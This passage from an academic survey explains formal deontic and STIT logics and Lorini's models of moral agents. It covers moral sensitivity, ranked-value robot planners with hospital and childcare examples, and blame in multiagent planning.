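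This equivalence does not hold for every way of assigning values over time. Some earlier work gave each whole history the value 1 or 0. Suppose the reviewer reaches a moment where all the remaining histories have the same value. All her choices are then equally good, so she ought to do only what is inevitable. Histories keep their values and no new ones are added, so she can never again have a duty she could break. But if she has broken her promise, she ought to apologise. That is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises from breaking another duty, and this way of assigning values makes it impossible.

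Van Berkel and Lyon consider two agents who each have two choices and a duty they could violate. There are three possible patterns of values. In the first, no contrary-to-duty obligation can arise later if at least one agent does its duty. In the second, none can arise if at least one agent fails. In the third, one can arise only if exactly one agent does its duty. Using real numbers as values can avoid these restrictions.

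Lorini's permanent violation is also a yes-or-no mark on the rest of a history. When every remaining history is bad, binary values leave an agent with no real duties, whereas Lorini's logic gives it a duty to do everything it isn't doing. Neither approach gives the reviewer a specific duty to apologise.

### Duties that change

In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Shuge Rong and Yifeng Ding combine a similar operator, Oₐ for "agent a ought to", with the tense operators X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). They aim partly to formalise Wesley Hohfeld's legal theory, which distinguishes eight basic legal relations. Four of these concern what people may or must do. If a has a claim against b that b apologise, then b has a duty to a to apologise, and both are written O_b[b]p.

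This formula does not mention a, the creditor. Rong and Ding acknowledge that an operator naming both a and b would be closer to Hohfeld, but add that they would then need principles for combining what b owes to different people into what b ought to do overall. Lorini's C(i:j) does name the creditor.

Hohfeld's other four relations concern the power, or lack of power, to change duties. Rong and Ding express a power of agent a as ◇[a]Xφ, which means that a can now see to it that φ holds at the next step. For example, if b offers to sell a phone to a, then a has the power to bring it about that, at the next step, a ought to pay and b ought to hand over the phone. The X is essential because present duties are the same on every history through the moment, so no present choice can change them. The same language can also describe the release that is a problem for Lorini's definition. With the chair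 as agent 2, ◇[2]X¬O₁[1]review means that the chair can see to it that, at the next step, the member has no duty to review.

As Rong and Ding also point out, the operator ◇ expresses what an agent is physically able to do, whereas a legal power is the ability to produce a legal effect through such an act. They suggest that the legal notion may be closer to a formula that is true when, now and always, a's doing φ would lead to the new duties at the next step.

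For a promise without a date, they propose FOₐ[a]φ, meaning that at some later time a ought to see to it that φ. Unlike Lorini's commitment, this requires a particular time when a ought to act at once. The model therefore contains a due date even if the promise did not, and failing to act then is a definite breach.

They also consider a borrower who has to pay interest until the loan is repaid. They write this as U(q, Oₐ[a]p), where q means that the borrower repays the loan and p means that the borrower pays interest. By their formal definition of U, this formula is true only if q eventually happens, so it also implies that the borrower will repay the loan.

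The logic has a complete set of axioms. The completeness proof merges worlds that agree on the finitely many formulas relevant to the one being tested, so only finite structures need to be considered. The logic's decidability follows from this proof.

Meder (2018), in *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck*, translated temporal STIT into higher-order logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and combined it with input/output logic, which treats norms as rules leading from conditions to obligations. Automatic theorem provers can then search for proofs in the combined system.

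## How a moral agent is modelled

A commitment in T-STIT specifies what an agent owes, but not whether the agent has any motive to deliver it. The reviewer may know that she owes the chair her reviews and still prefer to go to a concert. Lorini addressed motives in the DEON 2012 paper *On the logical foundations of moral agency*, which distinguishes an agent's desires from its moral values, and in the 2016 article *A logic for reasoning about moral agents*. The formulas below come from Lorini's 2017 slides on this work, *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*.

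### Desires, values and named actions

Lorini explains the two kinds of motive in *Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions*, a survey in the Journal of Applied Logics (2017). Desires come from bodily and personal needs, as when thirst makes someone want a glass of water. Moral values can motivate an agent without any such need, as when someone helps a poor person because she thinks the needy should be cared for. An external norm can also become a value. For example, a citizen who identifies with her country may come to pay her taxes because she thinks it is right, not only to avoid a penalty.

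In this model, a moral dilemma can be a conflict between two values or between a desire and a value. A Catholic soldier who feels obliged both to kill for his country and to respect human life faces the first kind. Adam and Eve face the second, because they desire the fruit they are forbidden to eat.

The 2012 paper uses a variant of STIT with explicit actions. Many moral values concern how an agent achieves a result, which [i] can't express. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) represents actions as the 2016 article does, using an approach based on the situation calculus, an older formalism for reasoning about change. For each agent, action and basic fact, the modeller specifies when the action makes the fact true and when it makes it false. If one action would make a fact true and a simultaneous action would make it false, the fact keeps its truth value.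 In the 2023 paper, the atom do(i,a) means that agent i now performs action a, so a value can forbid a specific action regardless of its results.

### Harsanyi's view and Sen's

Lorini contrasts two accounts of how moral values relate to preferences. The economist John Harsanyi treats desires and moral values as separate parameters that both affect an agent's utility, a number measuring how much the agent prefers an outcome. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen treats a moral value as a ranking of preference orders.

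Suppose the reviewer prefers the concert to reviewing. On Harsanyi's view, her sense of duty adds to the utility of reviewing, and if it adds enough, she prefers to review. On Sen's view, her sense of duty makes her rank another preference order, one that puts reviewing first, above her own. She can then still prefer the concert while judging that it would be better to prefer reviewing.

Lorini's formulas follow Harsanyi. This makes the agent's preferences easy to calculate, but the agent has only one preference order and no way of disapproving of it.

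### Moral sensitivity

The balance between desires and values depends on the agent's moral sensitivity m, which ranges from 0 to max. If m is 0 and the agent finds φ more pleasant than ψ, it prefers φ. If m is max and φ is better than ψ by the agent's moral values, it prefers φ. According to the survey, an agent with m at 0 is purely hedonistic, an agent with m at max is purely moral, and real agents are more or less moral.

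For the cases in between, the slides give inequalities without defining the scale or the operators. The inequalities fit a simple reading, on which every outcome has a pleasantness and a moral worth between 0 and max, and its utility is

(max − m) × pleasantness + m × moral worth.

Suppose agent i desires φ with strength k and ψ with strength g. Then i prefers φ to ψ, whatever its values, if

(max − m) × k > m × h + (max − m) × g

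for every h on the scale. The left side gives φ no moral worth at all, and the right side gives ψ a moral worth of h. The hardest case is h = max, so if the inequality holds there, no moral consideration can reverse the preference.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, and the reviewer desires the concert with strength 6 and reviewing with strength 3. If her sensitivity is 2, the left side is 8 × 6 = 48 and the right side is at most 2 × 10 + 8 × 3 = 44. She therefore prefers the concert even if reviewing has the highest possible moral worth and the concert has none.

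With a sensitivity of 5, the left side is 30 and the right side can reach 65, so her desires alone no longer determine which option she prefers. If the concert has no moral worth and reviewing has a moral worth of 8, she prefers reviewing, 55 to 30. If reviewing has a moral worth of only 2, she prefers the concert, 30 to 25.

We can rewrite the condition as (max − m) × (k − g) > m × max. On this scale, a difference of 3 between two desires is decisive only for whole-number sensitivities up to 2. At sensitivities of 5 or more, even a desire of 10 against one of 0 is not decisive. Lorini gives a matching condition for values, with m and max − m exchanged, which makes a difference of 3 between two values decisive only at sensitivities of 8 or more. At sensitivities from 3 to 7, a difference of 3 in desires or in values is not decisive, so we need to know both to predict what the agent prefers.

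This arithmetic assumes that desires and values can be measured on a common scale, so that a desire of strength 6 and a value of strength 6 count equally when m is 5. This is a strong assumption, and Lorini's later work mostly avoids it.

### From preference to choice

An agent can prefer something it believes to be impossible, so preferences alone don't determine what it will do. In the 2017 survey, φ is a goal of an agent if the agent considers φ possible and prefers φ to be true, other things being equal. A goal is motivating if the agent prefers every situation where the goal is achieved to every situation where it is not.

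In Lorini's example, Mary wants a Nikon reflex camera and wants to spend no more than 300 euros. In the shop she learns that all such cameras cost more. Both wishes are still goals, because each is achievable without the other. But she would rather go without a camera than spend more than 300 euros on one, so only the spending limit is a motivating goal, and she leaves without buying one.

The last step is a rule for choosing an action, given the agent's beliefs and preferences. The agent might maximise expected utility, or pick the action with the best worst-case outcome (maxmin) or the best possible outcome (maxmax). Its choice produces an intention to act now or later.

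Two papers from 2021 model parts of this without numbers. In *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, Lorini gives each agent one ordering of situations by plausibility and another by desirability. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations. The two orderings are independent, which excludes wishful thinking, and the agent's choices depend on a preference that combines them.

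*A Logic of Evaluation* (2021) derives preferences from values alone. One situation is at least as good as another if it satisfies every value the other satisfies. Lorini describes a doctor who values saving each of two patients but has only one ventilator. The two options are then incomparable, and by Lorini's definition of rational choice the doctor can rationally choose either. With numerical utilities, both choices would be rational only if their utilities were exactly equal.

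### A robot that ranks its plans

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), by Grandi, Lorini, Parker and the roboticist Rachid Alami, combines values with time in a planner that takes an initial state, a description of what each action does, a set of desires and a "value base", which sorts the robot's values into levels of priority. Desires and values are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single course of events. LTL has the operators "next" and "until", and its F and G include the present, like F\* and G\* in T-STIT. The planner doesn't need STIT operators because there is only one agent and its actions have deterministic effects, so each plan produces one history.

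The planner compares two plans level by level, starting with the most important values. One plan is better if it satisfies every value at that level that the other satisfies and at least one more, regardless of lower levels. If both satisfy the same values, the next level decides. If each satisfies a value that the other violates, the plans are incomparable. A second version instead counts the satisfied values at each level, so any two plans can be compared.

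The robot's desires form one more level, and a number called the degree of morality sets that level's position in the ranking. The desires come before all values at degree 1 and after all of them at the highest degree. The degree of morality serves the same purpose as moral sensitivity, but it changes the rank of the desires instead of weighting them.

In the paper's example, a hospital robot is delivering blood and someone is in its way. It can ask the person to move, which delays the delivery, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its next is never to annoy anyone. It desires to reach its destination, and to do so without delay. The ranking gives these results:

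| Degree of morality | Order of priority | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safety, politeness, desires | Ask | Ask |
| 2 | Safety, desires, politeness | Horn | Ask |
| 1 | Desires, safety, politeness | Horn | Horn |

Grandi and colleagues suggest using degree 2 for urgent deliveries and ruling out degree 1, so that the robot's goals can never override safety. They also point out that the robot can easily explain why it preferred one plan to another, because a particular value or set of values always determines its preference.

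The 2023 paper gives the main argument for ranking values instead of weighting them, which is that with weights, many minor values such as politeness could together outweigh safety. But a ranking allows no compensation, so the slightest violation of a higher value outweighs any benefit to lower ones. Values are also either satisfied or not, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that this is a poor fit for values that can be satisfied to a degree.

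In this planner, a duty to do something eventually must be fulfilled by the end of the plan, whereas a commitment in T-STIT can be postponed forever. If the robot hasn't reached its destination by the plan's last step, the formula "F destination" is false.

### How hard the planning is

Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time. The planner simulates each plan, checks which values hold on the resulting history, and compares the two lists. Deciding whether any plan of up to k steps is better than a given one is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Deciding whether the robot can satisfy all its values at once is also PSPACE-complete. Ordinary planning with a single goal is in the same class, so adding ranked values does not make planning harder in this sense.

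Their proof for the search problem has a gap. The algorithm keeps two complete plans in memory, but a limit k with only a few digits can allow plans far too long to store. The theorem still holds, because a nondeterministic algorithm can guess a better plan one action at a time, storing only the current state, the number of steps and what each value still requires. The theorem matters less for robots with short plans. If k is at most polynomial in the size of the rest of the input, we can guess a whole plan and check it quickly, which puts the problem in NP.

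### Planning among other agents

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* extends the planner to several agents with the same value base. If a central planner controls all of them, each joint plan still produces one history, and the ranking works as before. The example is a childcare robot, Rob, that shares toys between Adam and Beth. Its values, in order of priority, are that each child gets at least one toy, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that both children end up with the same number of toys. If Rob has only one toy, it can't satisfy all three values, and the best plan is to give the toy to one of the children, but if equality came first, the best plan would be to keep the toy.

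An agent that plans alone has to allow for whatever the others might do. Grandi and colleagues consider an optimistic agent, which compares the best outcomes of its plans, and a pessimistic agent, which compares the worst. Either agent may get no guidance from its comparison. Whatever Rob plans, Adam could block all its moves while Beth takes toys, so a pessimistic Rob considers all its plans equally bad. If several agents want a bin emptied and any of them could do it, an optimistic agent can justify doing nothing, because in the best case someone else empties it.

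The solution is to ask which value violations the agent could be blamed for. An agent is actively blameworthy for violating a value if its plan guarantees the violation and the violation was avoidable. This definition has the same structure as the deliberative STIT operator. An agent is passively blameworthy if, given what the others do, it could have prevented the violation by acting differently.

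In both examples, the agent can use blame to decide what to do. An agent that leaves the bin full risks passive blame, which it can avoid by emptying the bin. Rob can't guarantee that nobody will take a toy from anyone else, but it can make sure that it isn't to blame if someone does.

The paper doesn't turn blame into a full ranking of plans. It proves that deciding whether a plan makes an agent blameworthy is PSPACE-complete, and that comparing plans optimistically or pessimistically is too. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) adds a reason for agents to plan this way. If a bad outcome is avoidable and every agent chooses a plan under which it anticipates no responsibility for that outcome, the outcome does not happen.

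### Where the values and weights come from

Lorini's 2017 survey treats moral sensitivity as a personality trait, determined by culture or genes in humans and by the designer in artificial agents. The 2023 paper leaves open whether designers should impose an agent's values or let the agent learn them, so that the model can accommodate many kinds of agent. Others have tried both. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) includes written instructions that give the language model GPT-5.4 a strict order of moral values and tell it to follow the highest one when they conflict. This order resembles a value base, but GPT-5.4 has to interpret the words, whereas Grandi and colleagues' planner checks formulas. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead infers values from preferences and behaviour.

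A third option is to calculate moral worth from the situation. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instructs a language model to maximise

(1 − t) × own payoff + t × moral payoff,

where the moral payoff is what the agent would expect to receive if the other player adopted the same strategy. This has the same form as Lorini's utility, with t in place of m/max, but nobody has to supply a list of values. The designer still has to choose t.

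Lorini's slides also suggest how a weight might arise without a designer. They describe players of a prisoner's dilemma who feel guilt when they violate a fairness norm. The norm measures an outcome by the worst-off player's payoff. A player's guilt is its sensitivity κ times the difference between the highest such payoff it could have achieved, given the other player's move, and the actual one. The player's utility is its own payoff minus its guilt.

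Suppose two cooperators receive 3 each, two defectors receive 1 each, and a lone defector receives 5 while the cooperator receives 0. A player who defects against a cooperator then has a utility of 5 − 3κ, where κ is the player's sensitivity to guilt, so cooperating is better if κ is above 2/3. But a player who cooperates with a defector also feels guilt, because defecting would have raised the lowest payoff, its own, from 0 to 1. Defecting is therefore the better reply to a defector, however sensitive to guilt the player is.

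With R. Mühlenbernd, Lorini studied populations that play this game repeatedly and learn from experience. More sensitive players tended to gain more in the long run, and evolution selected relatively high sensitivities. This could explain why agents come to care about fairness. A designer cannot use it to decide how much a hospital robot should care, because a weight that benefits the agent may not be the right one.

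### Is weighing enough?

In Lorini's theory, a purely moral agent fully follows its own moral values, whatever they are. A robot with cruel values and maximum sensitivity to them would qualify. The theory thus measures how strongly values motivate an agent but does not assess whether those values are good.

Lorini gives a partial reply in *A Logic of Evaluation*, where he argues that agents who share the same ultimate principles can still have different values because they differ in what they know or believe. For example, Ann and Bob both think that unfair acts are deplorable, but Ann understands fairness as maximising total utility and Bob understands it as helping the worst-off. Differences in values are therefore compatible with an objective morality. But this only explains how well-meaning agents can disagree, and the logic doesn't exclude cruel values.

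Lorini treats weighing as only one part of moral agency. His slides also list recognising society's norms, following them without fear of punishment, attributing responsibility to oneself and others, and feeling emotions such as guilt. The 2023 planner covers some of this by accounting for anticipated blame, but it assumes that every agent has the same values and perfect information, and that the effects of actions are certain.

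Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) drop the last of these assumptions in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. Their planner handles actions with uncertain outcomes and several moral theories at once, and they test it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Each moral consideration has its own measure of moral worth and its own way of combining worth with probability, so the planner doesn't need a common scale. It chooses a plan using the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, which evaluates how well a decision could be defended afterwards under each possible outcome.
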